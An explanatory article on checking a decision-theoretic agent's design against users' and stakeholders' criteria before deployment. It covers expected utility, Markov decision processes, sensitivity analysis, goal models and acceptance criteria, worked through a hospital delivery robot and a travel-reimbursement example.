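# Checking a Decision-Theoretic Agent's Design Against Its Users' Criteria Before Deployment

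## What is a decision-theoretic agent, and what can be checked before it is used?

A decision-theoretic agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by calculating which one has the best outcomes on average. It calculates from a description of its situation, a number for how good each possible outcome would be, and the probability of each outcome given each action. Engineers have used this approach for delivery robots, driving and aircraft collision avoidance. They build such agents for end users, who will judge them by their own standards. An agent may also affect other people, called stakeholders, such as patients in a corridor or passengers in another aircraft. Designers want to know before deployment whether users and stakeholders will be content with the agent. Mathematics can answer part of this question. The rest is harder because the agent calculates from a written description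 of the world, while users judge it by what happens in the world itself.

### Expected utility

The number for how good an outcome is goes by the name of utility, and the average that the agent maximises is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, for an act $A$, as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Put the utility of walking dry but encumbered at 5, of getting wet at 0, and of walking dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella scores 0.6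 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. A designer therefore needs to know how much a user prefers one outcome to another, and a bare ranking will not do. The scale is free, though: multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the choice.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 justifies assigning such numbers to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out the theorem's four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles. Their preferences never run in a circle. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not change the preference. Anyone who meets these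 conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Real people often break them, so a utility function in a machine is usually an idealisation of its user, and eliciting one from a user is a separate problem.

### Markov decision processes

The umbrella example involves a single choice, but a robot makes thousands, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. The standard model for such a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) explains it with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory.

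A state in an MDP describes the system at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether it holds coffee, and whether mail is waiting. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state. For example, a move to the next room might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. A reward function assigns a number to taking each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future.

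An agent's state representation consists of the distinctions that it can perceive or store and on which its choices can depend. Designers choose which features to include, and each one multiplies the number of states. The office robot's six features give 400 states, and one more yes-or-no feature would make it 800. But leaving a feature out can make it impossible to express what a user wants. If the user wants mail never to sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes, no reward function over those 400 states can express this, because no state records how long the mail has waited. Boutilier and colleagues add the waiting time to the state and accept the larger model.

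A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value in state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the rule, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

In words, the value of being here is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the action leads, shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. (The reward $R$ here already has the cost of the action taken off.) This is expected utility again, with whole histories as the outcomes. The best achievable value satisfies

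$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

and an optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ takes, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum. The unknown $V^{*}$ stands on both sides, but a computer can start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess and repeat. The guesses converge on the true function. This procedure is value iteration. When the process has no fixed end, some optimal policy depends on the state alone, so the finished product can be a table with one action per state. Designers can compute the table in advance, load it into the device, and read it before anyone switches the device on.

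The designers wrote the reward function, and it may differ from user utility, which measures how good the outcomes are by the user's own standards. The two equations do not require them to agree.

So far we have assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in. When it doesn't, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Boutilier and colleagues give their robot a sensor that works only in the mailroom, misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. The robot therefore keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after each observation. If it starts with a 50% probability that mail is waiting, one positive reading raises that to about 95%. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are these belief states, so its policy maps belief states to actions. But there are infinitely many belief states,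 and no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP that has no fixed end, so designers often use approximations. Partial observation also means that the agent can base its choices only on what it has observed and remembered, while the people around it judge the results by what actually happened.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Consider an invented robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The short route takes 2 minutes and has a 0.05 chance of startling a patient. The long route takes 5 minutes and has no such chance. Utility is minus the minutes, minus $w$ for each startled patient, so $w$ is the number of minutes of delay that would be as bad as startling one person. The expected utilities are

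$$EU(\text{short}) = -2 - 0.05\,w \qquad\qquad EU(\text{long}) = -5$$

| $w$ | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3 | −5 | short |
| 60 | −5 | −5 | tie |
| 100 | −7 | −5 | long |

The choice changes at $w = 60$ because, over twenty deliveries, the short route saves an hour and startles one patient on average. The long route is better for anyone who would rather lose the hour than startle the patient. This example is about as small as an MDP can be, with one state that requires a decision, two actions, and a policy with a single row.

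### Three ways for the design to fail

If people on the ward are unhappy with the robot once it is in service, the cause may be what the state representation leaves out, the utilities, or how the robot uses the utilities to choose an action.

The state representation may omit a feature the robot needs to choose well. For example, the 0.05 chance of startling a patient might be an average over two situations. On a quarter of runs, patients are walking in the short corridor and the chance is 0.2; on the rest, the corridor is empty and the chance is zero. A robot that could detect the difference would take the long route when the corridor was busy and the short route otherwise, averaging −2.75 for both $w = 20$ and $w = 100$. Without that feature in its state, the robot must take the same route on every run, and its best choice averages −3 when $w = 20$ and −5 when $w = 100$.

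If the 0.05 were wrong, that would also be a fault in the robot's description of the ward, but counting startled patients over enough runs would correct it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious case, in which a driving agent learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The agent cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance, where it should pull over, from a road without one, where it should drive on, and more practice in that simulator will not teach it the difference. The paper counts a simulator state as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in even one of the real situations that map to it, so a long run of good reports about a state does not establish that it is safe.

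The utilities can be wrong even when everything else in the design is right. Suppose the designers set $w = 20$ but the ward's own figure is 100. The robot takes the short route, which scores −3 by its reward function but −7 by user utility, while the long route would have scored −5. If the designers had set $w = 70$, the robot would have taken the long route, as it would with 100, because both values are above 60. An error in a utility does harm when it moves the value across a threshold where the robot's choice changes, and these thresholds depend on the probabilities. If the chance of startling someone were 0.04, the threshold would be 75, and a robot with $w = 70$ would wrongly take the short route.

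Other agents take actions that do not follow from their utilities. If a programmer types 0.005 instead of 0.05 in the routine that compares the routes, the robot will take the short one even at $w = 100$. A less obvious cause is looking too few steps ahead. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, the robot earns 3 for each step with no coffee request outstanding and 1 for each step with no mail outstanding. Delivering mail always works, and delivering coffee works three times in ten. With three steps left, going for coffee first is worth 2.43 and going for mail first is worth 2.0. With two steps left, coffee is worth 0.9 and mail is worth 1. A planner that looked only two steps ahead to save time would therefore wrongly go for mail first when three steps remained, and a reviewer would find no mistake in its rewards or probabilities.

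These faults can be hard to tell apart from an agent's behaviour alone. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a method for inferring from behaviour which features an agent's state representation lacks. One simulated agent could not distinguish red from green. When 30% of its actions were also noise, a version of the method that did not allow for noise attributed the stray actions to additional blind spots, so errors in acting were reported as errors in perceiving. This is a good reason to check the parts of a design separately, which designers can do before deployment, while they still have the parts in separate pieces.

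### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. Verification checks that a design meets its written specification. Validation checks that the design, and the specification itself, give users what they need. *Empirical evaluation of decision support systems* (Sojda, 2007) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's formula that verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification checks a product against each "shall" in the approved requirements, and validation checks it against what customers and other stakeholders expect of it in the environment where they will use it.

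Suppose the hospital's specification requires the robot to take the route with the higher expected utility, at $w = 20$ and a startle chance of 0.05. A robot that takes the short route passes verification, and one that compares the routes incorrectly may fail. Only validation can reveal that the ward's own $w$ is 100, or that the corridor fills up on a quarter of runs, because verification checks the design against a specification that contains the same mistakes.

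Sojda argues that verification has to come first, since developers can otherwise tune a system until its outputs look right while its reasoning stays wrong. If the robot is mistakenly given $w = 20$, and a second mistake multiplies every startle chance by ten, it scores the short route at −12 and goes the long way, as a ward with $w = 100$ would want. In a quieter corridor, where the true chance is 0.02, the same mistakes lead to the wrong route. Under the ward's weight, the short route scores −4 there and the long route −5, but the robot computes −6 for the short route and still goes the long way.

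Validation can also begin before the system is finished. NASA's guidance allows it in every phase of development, using models in place of the end product, and recommends doing it early, while changing direction is still cheap. For systems that can't be tested as a whole, Sojda lists substitutes: comparing outputs with historical records, consulting independent panels of experts, varying the inputs to see whether the outputs change sensibly, and testing components. Sojda built a system to advise on managing trumpeter swans and tested it by comparing its predicted distribution of the birds over 13 years with the observed numbers.

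### What designers have in hand, and what they lack

Before deployment, the designers of a decision-theoretic agent have its model, reward function, computed policy and usually a simulator. They can read the model and reward function, recompute the policy, and run the simulator as often as they like. They can't yet observe the agent on the hospital ward where it will be used, with real patients and irregular hours.

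Developers tend to check autonomous systems by running them. In a 2025 survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 37 developers answered a question about how they had verified and validated their models. Testing was the most common method (30%), followed by simulation (24%) and manual review (20%), while automated analysis of the model made up 10%. The sample is small and covers many kinds of autonomous systems, but it suggests that developers seldom use the checks that an explicit model and reward function make possible. Simulation can be necessary because, as Corso, Moss and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020), some systems are too complex for formal proof and real-world trials can be dangerous.

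Still, a simulator's results depend on the figures its builders enter. If they entered 0.05, a million simulated deliveries will give almost exactly 0.05, and the ward's true figure will be as uncertain as before. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in smart homes by running matched commands in a simulator and on real lamps recorded by a camera. Its measure is false clearance risk, the probability that a property fails in deployment given that the simulator passed it. The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the camera recorded 42 failures, all shorter than a second, such as a lamp still shining a tenth of a second after the command to switch it off. That delay hardly matters for a lamp but might for other devices, depending on the user's criteria. A second simulator did not help, because it agreed with the first on every case that both covered. Only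 measurement on the real devices exposed the failures that both had missed.

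## How do users' wishes become utilities and acceptance criteria?

Users seldom state their criteria in a form that a machine can use, so someone has to translate them before the agent can be checked. Staff on the hospital ward might tell the robot's designers that medicine should arrive quickly and that the robot should not frighten anyone. The designers can turn this into a utility function, which sets how much extra delivery time is acceptable to avoid startling one patient. They can instead set thresholds, such as a longest acceptable delivery time and a highest acceptable chance of startling someone. The two forms can favour different designs.

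### Trade-offs and thresholds

Suppose the robot has a third option: it can take the short corridor slowly, which takes 4.2 minutes and has a 0.02 chance of startling a patient. The ward requires that no delivery take more than 4.5 minutes and that the chance of startling someone not exceed 0.03. As before, $w$ is the cost of startling one person, in minutes of delay.

| Design | Minutes | Chance of startling | Utility, $w = 20$ | Utility, $w = 100$ | Meets both limits |
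|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, fast | 2 | 0.05 | −3 | −7 | no |
| Short route, slow | 4.2 | 0.02 | −4.6 | −6.2 | yes |
| Long route | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | no |

Only the slow run meets both limits, yet no value of $w$ makes it the best choice. It beats the fast run only if $w$ is above 73, and the long route only if $w$ is below 40. A designer who replaced the ward's limits with a single weight therefore could not reproduce the ward's choice. A utility function that dropped steeply at 4.5 minutes and at 0.03 could, but it would encode the same limits.

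Thresholds have their own drawbacks. They do not rank the designs that pass, they treat a delivery of 4.6 minutes the same as one of 40, and they reject every design if they are too strict. Designers can combine thresholds with utilities by discarding every design that fails a threshold and choosing the remaining design with the highest utility.

### A goal model with numbers in it

Software engineers often record what people want in a goal model, a diagram that breaks a goal into subgoals and finally into tasks. *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, by Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos, extends one such notation, iStar 2.0, so that a program can compute a policy from the diagram. Its example is a researcher with a last-minute chance to attend a meeting. She will go only if her department reimburses her, but she has to book before she can apply. She can buy a refundable or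 a non-refundable ticket, fill in a paper or an online form, and send the form to a committee or to the head of department. All three steps must succeed.

Ordinary iStar diagrams leave out the possibility that a task fails, and show only that a task "helps" or "hurts" a quality such as privacy. The extension gives each task a set of possible effects, each with a probability.

| Task | Possible effects |
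|---|---|
| Book either ticket | success 0.95, failure 0.05 |
| Fill in the paper form | arrives 0.7, arrives with problems 0.2, goes missing 0.1 |
| Fill in the online form | arrives 0.89, arrives with problems 0.1, goes missing 0.01 |
| Apply to the committee | approval 0.9 after a paper form, 0.5 after an online one |
| Apply to the head of department | approval 0.7 |

The committee's two figures differ because a more lenient subcommittee reads the paper forms. So an early choice can change the odds of a later one, which makes even a small model hard to work out by eye.

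Each quality the researcher cares about has a utility table, which scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 1. On cost, a successful trip scores 1.0 with the cheaper non-refundable ticket and 0.7 with the refundable one. On avoiding a loss of money, the refundable ticket scores 1.0 and the non-refundable one 0. On privacy, applying to the head scores 0.8 and applying to the committee 0.2, because the whole committee would learn of her research plans. Efficiency covers both preparing the application and getting approval. For preparation, a trouble-free online form scores 1.0 and a trouble-free paper form 0.7. For approval, the head scores 1.0 and the committee 0.5.

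Priority weights $w_i$ then combine the scores $u_i$ into one utility for each final state $s$:

$$U(s) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(s)$$

The researcher's weights are 0.3 for cost, 0.3 for privacy, 0.2 for avoiding a loss and 0.2 for efficiency, with nine-tenths of the last going to the preparation of the form. A trip with a refundable ticket, a trouble-free online form and approval from the head therefore scores

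$$0.3(0.7) + 0.3(0.8) + 0.2(1.0) + 0.2(1.0) = 0.85$$

The next step is to translate the diagram into DT-Golog, a programming language for planning under uncertainty. A DT-Golog program specifies some of an agent's actions and leaves other choices open, and its interpreter makes those choices to maximise expected utility. Each task in the diagram becomes an action with a probabilistic outcome, and an arrow from one step to another becomes a precondition for the later action. Subgoals that must all succeed become required steps, and alternatives become open choices. The weighted utilities become the reward, given once, at the end of a successful plan. The interpreter works backwards from the final states, much as value iteration does, but over a limited number of steps and without a discount.

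The resulting policy tells the researcher to book a refundable ticket, then fill in the online form, then apply to the head of department, and to stop if any step fails. It succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.66 and has an expected utility of 0.55. The same tables give these values for the four policies that use a refundable ticket:

| Form and approver | Chance of success | Expected utility |
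|---|---|---|
| Online, head | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Paper, head | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Paper, committee | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Online, committee | 0.47 | 0.30 |

A researcher who insisted on at least a 70% chance of going would have to reject the policy with the highest utility and send a paper form to the committee. Liaskos and colleagues get the same policy when they set the interpreter to maximise the probability of success instead of utility.

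Changing the weights also changes the program's advice. With all the weight on cost, the program recommends a non-refundable ticket, a paper form and the committee. If 0.3 of the weight moves from cost to avoiding a loss, it recommends the refundable ticket again. With 0.6 on privacy and 0.4 on efficiency, it recommends the online form, the head and either ticket.

The cost-only recommendation depends on the reward coming only after a successful trip, which a user could easily miss. The cost table also scores refusals, giving 0.7 if the researcher can return her ticket and 0 if she can't, but under this reward those scores never affect the result. If $g$ is the chance of approval, the non-refundable ticket scores in proportion to $g$ and the refundable one in proportion to $0.7g$, so the non-refundable ticket scores higher even when approval is very unlikely. Liaskos and colleagues explain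 the recommendation by the high chance of success, but the chance of approval doesn't affect which ticket scores higher. If refusals counted as the table says, the refundable ticket would be better whenever $g$ was below 0.7, which is probably closer to what someone trying to save money would want.

### Which numbers need care

Liaskos and colleagues tested the method by simulating the travel case 50 times, with 100 runs each time. The recommended policies succeeded more often and earned more utility than random choices, and the computed values fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the translation works, but the simulation took its numbers from the model, so it doesn't test whether those numbers are right.

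The probabilities could come from a department's records, but no such records exist for utilities, so someone has to ask. Liaskos and colleagues suggest pairwise comparisons, in which the researcher compares the alternatives at each choice on one quality at a time and then compares the qualities with one another. Even this small model needs many such answers, and some of them hardly matter.

Sensitivity analysis finds which numbers affect the policy. The analyst moves one number from 0 to 1 in small steps, such as 0.05, recomputes the policy at each step, and notes where it changes. Of the eight utility values that the paper varies in this way, five never change the policy. For example, the researcher gets the same advice however efficient she says the committee is. The advice does change when her privacy score for the head falls from 0.8 to 0.32, or when her privacy score for the committee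 rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

The weights need more attention. When one weight changes, the others scale in proportion to keep the total at 1. The advice is most sensitive to the weight on avoiding a loss. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 switches the advice to a non-refundable ticket, as does raising the weight on cost from 0.3 to 0.49. A non-refundable ticket scores 0.3 higher on cost but 1.0 lower on avoiding a loss, so it is better once 0.3 times the cost weight exceeds the weight on avoiding a loss. An interviewer with time for only one careful question should therefore ask the researcher how much a lost fare would matter to her compared with a cheaper trip.

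But varying one number at a time can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the true privacy scores are 0.55 for the head and 0.45 for the committee. Either change alone leaves the advice the same. Together they lower the expected utility of the online form and the head to 0.50 and raise that of the paper form and the committee to 0.51, so the advice changes. Numbers from the same interview may well be wrong together, so it makes sense for an analyst to vary them in pairs.

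The method also slows down sharply as models grow. The travel case takes a fraction of a second. For randomly built models, the interpreter took 1.4 seconds with 50 goals and tasks, 354 seconds with 60, and more than four and a half hours with 70. With 80, it did not finish within the five-hour limit. Models assembled from real ones, such as a meeting scheduler and a geriatric clinic, took longer at smaller sizes. Those with 55 goals and tasks took 285 seconds, and those with 65 exceeded the limit. Solving time grows this quickly because $x$ tasks that can each succeed or fail produce at least $2^{2x}$ states. Sensitivity analysis adds more time because it solves the model repeatedly. At 285 seconds each, the 21 recomputations needed to test a single number take about 100 minutes. If a model splits into parts that do not affect one another, analysts can solve each part separately.

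The same kind of diagram can also work for agents that learn by trial and error. *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*, by Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, generates a training simulator from an extended goal model. One of its examples is a furniture maker choosing suppliers and workshops. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) builds the reward function itself from a goal tree. Each goal at the bottom of the tree has a utility function that a sensor can compute, each branch has an adjustable weight, and a pass through the tree adds up the weighted utilities.

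Adding scores together can turn a requirement into a trade-off. In the goal models that Chan and colleagues start from, a parent goal joined to its subgoals by "and" is satisfied only if every subgoal is. In their reward function, however, the parent's value is the sum of its subgoals' values. In one of their examples, a rover must park both aligned with the markings and centred in the space. If the designer scores each error and minimises the total, an alignment error of 0.4 with no centring error is as good as an error of 0.2 on each, even if a rover 0.4 out of line would block the next space. A designer who requires both has to keep a separate limit on each error.

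### Acceptance criteria in user stories

Many software teams write requirements as user stories, which follow the pattern "As (role), I want to (do something), so that (reason)". Each story has acceptance criteria, the conditions under which users will accept the system's behaviour. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) add system stories, which restate a user's wish as something the system must be able to do, and automatically check the acceptance criteria of both kinds of story.

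A criterion has three parts. "Given" states the preconditions, "when" names the trigger, and "then" describes what should follow immediately, eventually, always or never. For example, a criterion for a calendar assistant might be "Given a free time slot, when someone requests an appointment in it, then the assistant books the appointment and the slot is no longer free." The checker reads execution traces, which are time-stamped logs of what each agent perceived, believed and chose. If the trigger occurs with its preconditions met but the expected behaviour doesn't follow, the checker reports a strong failure. If the trigger never occurs, or occurs only without its preconditions, it reports a weak failure, which may mean the criterion is wrong or the test runs were too narrow.

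Rodriguez and colleagues applied this check to a simulator that emergency services were trying out for planning bushfire evacuations. Its simulated residents select plans according to their beliefs and goals and do not calculate expected utilities, but the same check would work on the logs of an agent that does. The team wrote three stories with nine criteria and checked them against the traces of 40 residents. The preconditions and trigger of a criterion occurred together 7,462 times, and the checker reported six failures. In all six, the simulation stopped before a resident who should eventually have begun to evacuate had done so, and in a longer run they all did. The team then planted 35 errors in correct traces, and the checker found every one, so it evidently checks traces well. The high pass rate is weaker evidence about the simulator, because the team had derived the stories, with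 its developer, from a program that experts had already accepted.

This check comes late because designers must build and run the agent to get traces. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Yoosef Abushark and colleagues, who compared requirements with the agents' plans before implementation. Designers of a decision-theoretic agent can check its policy in a similar way. For every state that matches the "given" and "when" parts, they look up the action and see whether it is acceptable. This includes states that a test run might never reach. Traces are still useful afterwards because they can expose a program that does not carry out the approved policy.

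Criteria of this kind also need careful wording when outcomes depend on chance. The best policy in the travel case fails 34% of the time. If the criterion were "then the researcher obtains approval", about a third of the policy's runs would count as faults, even though the policy did what its user wanted. The criterion should describe the choice ("then she applies to the head") or set a success rate across many runs.

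### Whose criteria count

The travel model has a single actor. It assigns no utilities to the department that pays for the ticket, which might prefer a cheaper one, or to the head who reads the applications, who might prefer fewer. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats such omissions as a source of failure in their own right. An AI system can transparently pursue exactly the objective its makers intended and still serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects, and expects the worst failures where the two groups are different people. In predictive policing, for example, the neighbourhoods most affected by a system have the least power to correct it. The question is then whether a system is aligned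 enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

LaCroix objects that settling a disagreement by averaging smooths over legitimate differences. In the hospital robot example, suppose the nurses, who wait for the medicine, set $w$ at 20, and the patients set it at 100. At the average of 60, the fast run and the long route tie at −5, so a sharp conflict looks like indifference. The slow run scores −5.4 and comes last, although both groups rank it second. If the groups set thresholds instead, with the nurses accepting at most 4.5 minutes and the patients a chance of at most 0.03, the slow run satisfies both groups, and they don't have to agree on a weight. With stricter limits, however, it might be that no design passes, and someone would have to decide whose limit to relax.

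That someone needs authority, which is why LaCroix regards alignment as a problem of governance, to be managed through institutions such as public consultations, audits and complaint procedures. On a rival view, people who disagree about values can still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them, and a system is aligned if it follows the outcome. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure would not correct a poor measure of what people want or make an opaque system easier to inspect, and that those with more power and expertise would dominate it. The first part of the reply is convincing, because a ward could vote fairly on $w$ and still have the wrong figure for how often the robot startles people. The argument is weaker for narrow agents. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more kinds of people, so a robot that carries medicine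 along two corridors is among the easier cases.

### When no single utility function fits

Even one person's wishes may not fit on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people hold values with no common measure, so for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, an extra hundred dollars on one side would decide the choice, but for many people it would not. The paper cites experiments in which people had such incomplete preferences.

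A utility function cannot represent options that a person is unable to compare, because it gives every option a number and so either ranks any two options or treats them as equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't answer this objection, since it assumes that a person can compare any two gambles. An interviewer who asks the researcher to weigh privacy against cost will get a number whether or not she had a view beforehand, and that number will look as reliable as the others. The number also leaves out her reasons, which designers would need to predict what she would want in a new situation.

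Defenders of utility functions can reply that an agent has to do something in every state, so its choices will imply some ranking whatever its designers believe about values. Listing a person's comparisons one by one instead would take enormous space and give no guidance in new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful as compact approximations, and that in some narrow tasks people are willing to trade their values against each other. Weighing minutes against startled patients may be such a task, but helping someone think about emigrating, as a general-purpose assistant might, is not.

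Designers can also use richer forms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities with a separate number for each value, utilities given as ranges, rankings that give one value absolute priority over another, and maximising some values while keeping others within limits. Each form has a drawback. Under absolute priority, for example, the smallest gain in the first value outweighs any loss in the second.

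Sensitivity analysis can show whether a range is precise enough to settle a choice. Suppose the ward can say only that $w$ lies between 70 and 100. The long route scores better at every value in that range, so the designers can go ahead without an exact figure. If the range is 40 to 100, the fast run scores anywhere from −4 to −7 and the long route scores −5, so the ward's stated preferences do not settle the choice. The designers can then ask the ward to decide this case. If they entered the midpoint of 70 instead, the robot would take the long route on every run without anyone on the ward having chosen it.

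## How can an agent be judged by things it cannot perceive?

In the hospital example, people on the ward care whether the robot startles patients, but its sensors might report only its speed, its battery charge and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Better sensors would narrow this gap but probably not close it, because people also judge machines by qualities such as safety that no sensor measures directly.

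Designers can build an agent's choices only on distinctions that its artificial perception supports, but end users want to evaluate it by safety, opportunity or throughput (the amount of work it gets done). In *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, Schoppers and Shapiro (1998) therefore state the objective in the users' terms, whether or not the agent can perceive what those terms describe. The designers calculate this objective and use the result to improve the design, so the agent never has to calculate it.

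### A model in the users' terms

A sensitivity analysis links evaluation back to design. Schoppers and Shapiro take the gradient of a time-averaged objective with respect to the state transitions that the agent influences. This gradient consists of the rates at which the average changes as each transition probability changes. The steps come from the standard theory of Markov chains, which Cao (2009) sets out for engineers in *Stochastic learning and optimization*. Once the designers choose a policy, an MDP reduces to a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

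The designers begin by describing the states as users would, for example "the ward is calm" and "the ward is disturbed". They then work out how the ward moves between these states when the robot follows its policy $\pi$. If the robot acts on its latest sensor reading $o$, the probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,\pi(o))$$

The robot's action depends only on $o$, but the action's effect also depends on $s$, so a robot that cannot perceive calm can still create or destroy it.

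Next the designers give each state a user value $u(s)$ and find the share of time $\mu(s)$ that the system spends there in the long run. These shares add up to 1 and satisfy $\mu(s')=\sum_s \mu(s)P(s'\mid s)$, which means that the system enters each state as often as it leaves. The long-run average of user value is then

$$J=\sum_s \mu(s)\,u(s)$$

For the gradient, the designers also need to know how much better it is to be in one state than in another, counting everything that follows. Cao calls this quantity the performance potential. With $h(s)$ for the potential of state $s$, it satisfies

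$$h(s)=u(s)-J+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s')$$

Suppose a redesign shifts a small probability $\delta$, in state $s$, from next state $x$ to next state $y$. The average changes by approximately

$$\Delta J\approx \delta\,\mu(s)\,[h(y)-h(x)]$$

The benefit of a change depends on how often the system is in the state it applies to and how much better the new destination is than the old one. The designers make the change that helps most, recompute the gradient for the new design, and repeat.

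Gradients of this kind predate 1997. *Markov Chain Design Problems* presented a gradient algorithm for designing systems modelled as Markov chains and tried it on a simple queue. Glynn (1986), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Stationary Probabilities of a Markov Chain*, surveyed ways to compute how a long-run cost responds to uncertain parameters. Schoppers and Shapiro's proposal is distinctive in its objective, which belongs to the people who will judge the agent.

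But a long-run average is a poor objective for irreversible harm. Cao's basic formulas assume that the system can get from any state to any other. If a robot would eventually cause a permanent injury under every design, the long-run average would be the same whether the injury came after a week or a century. Users who care about that difference need another measure, such as the discounted value used for MDPs or the expected time until the accident.

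### A ward that is calm or disturbed

Suppose that in each ten-minute period a calm ward becomes disturbed with probability $a = 0.1$, and a disturbed ward becomes calm with probability $b = 0.4$. A calm period has a user value of 1 and a disturbed one has 0, so $J$ is simply the share of time that the ward is calm. In the long run the ward must become disturbed as often as it recovers, so $\mu(\text{calm})\,a = \mu(\text{disturbed})\,b$, and therefore

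$$J=\frac{b}{a+b}=\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.8$$

Differentiating with respect to each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=-\frac{b}{(a+b)^2}=-1.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}=\frac{a}{(a+b)^2}=0.4$$

Lowering the chance of a disturbance by one percentage point is thus worth four times as much as raising the chance of recovery by one point. A direct calculation confirms this. With $a = 0.09$ the ward is calm 81.6% of the time, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, or about 23 minutes a day. With $b = 0.41$ it is calm 80.4% of the time, a gain of 0.4 points, or about 6 minutes a day.

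The potentials explain the factor of four. In the calm state, the equation for $h$ reduces to $0.1\,[h(\text{calm})-h(\text{disturbed})]=0.2$, so the two potentials differ by 2. This means a ward that starts calm will have, on average, two more calm periods than one that starts disturbed. Preventing a disturbance and ending one both gain these two periods. But the ward is calm 80% of the time, so it has four times as many chances to prevent a disturbance as to end one.

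The comparison is per percentage point, but a design may not improve in equal percentage-point steps. Cutting $a$ by a tenth, to 0.09, helps about as much as raising $b$ by a tenth, to 0.44. Halving $a$ has exactly the same effect as doubling $b$, because the share depends only on their ratio. The designers therefore have to combine the gradient with an estimate of how much effort each percentage point of change would take.

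Most changes to a robot also affect several transitions. Suppose slowing it down slightly lowers $a$ by 0.01, because patients have more warning, but lowers $b$ by 0.03, because the robot spends longer in the corridor and gets in the nurses' way. The net gain is about 1.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.004. A designer who considered only the disturbances prevented would expect a gain of about 0.016, four times as large.

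Following the gradient of calm alone could also produce a useless robot. If every journey risks disturbing patients, repeated improvements would eventually keep the robot in the pharmacy. The user value has to include deliveries too, using weights or limits like those designers obtain from users' stated wishes.

### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are known. Before deployment, the designers might get these figures from a simulator, a short trial or a similar ward. In a trial, they can use information that the robot lacks, such as a nurse's record of disturbances that its sensors would not detect.

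Such records have to be long. Over 100 periods, or about 17 hours, observers would see roughly 80 calm periods and 20 disturbed ones. The standard error, or typical sampling error, would be 0.034 in $a$ and 0.11 in $b$. Multiplying these by the derivatives gives errors of 0.054 and 0.044 in the share of calm time, or about 0.07 together, which is more than four times the gain from lowering $a$ by 0.01. Observers would need about two weeks of records to reduce the error to the size of the gain.

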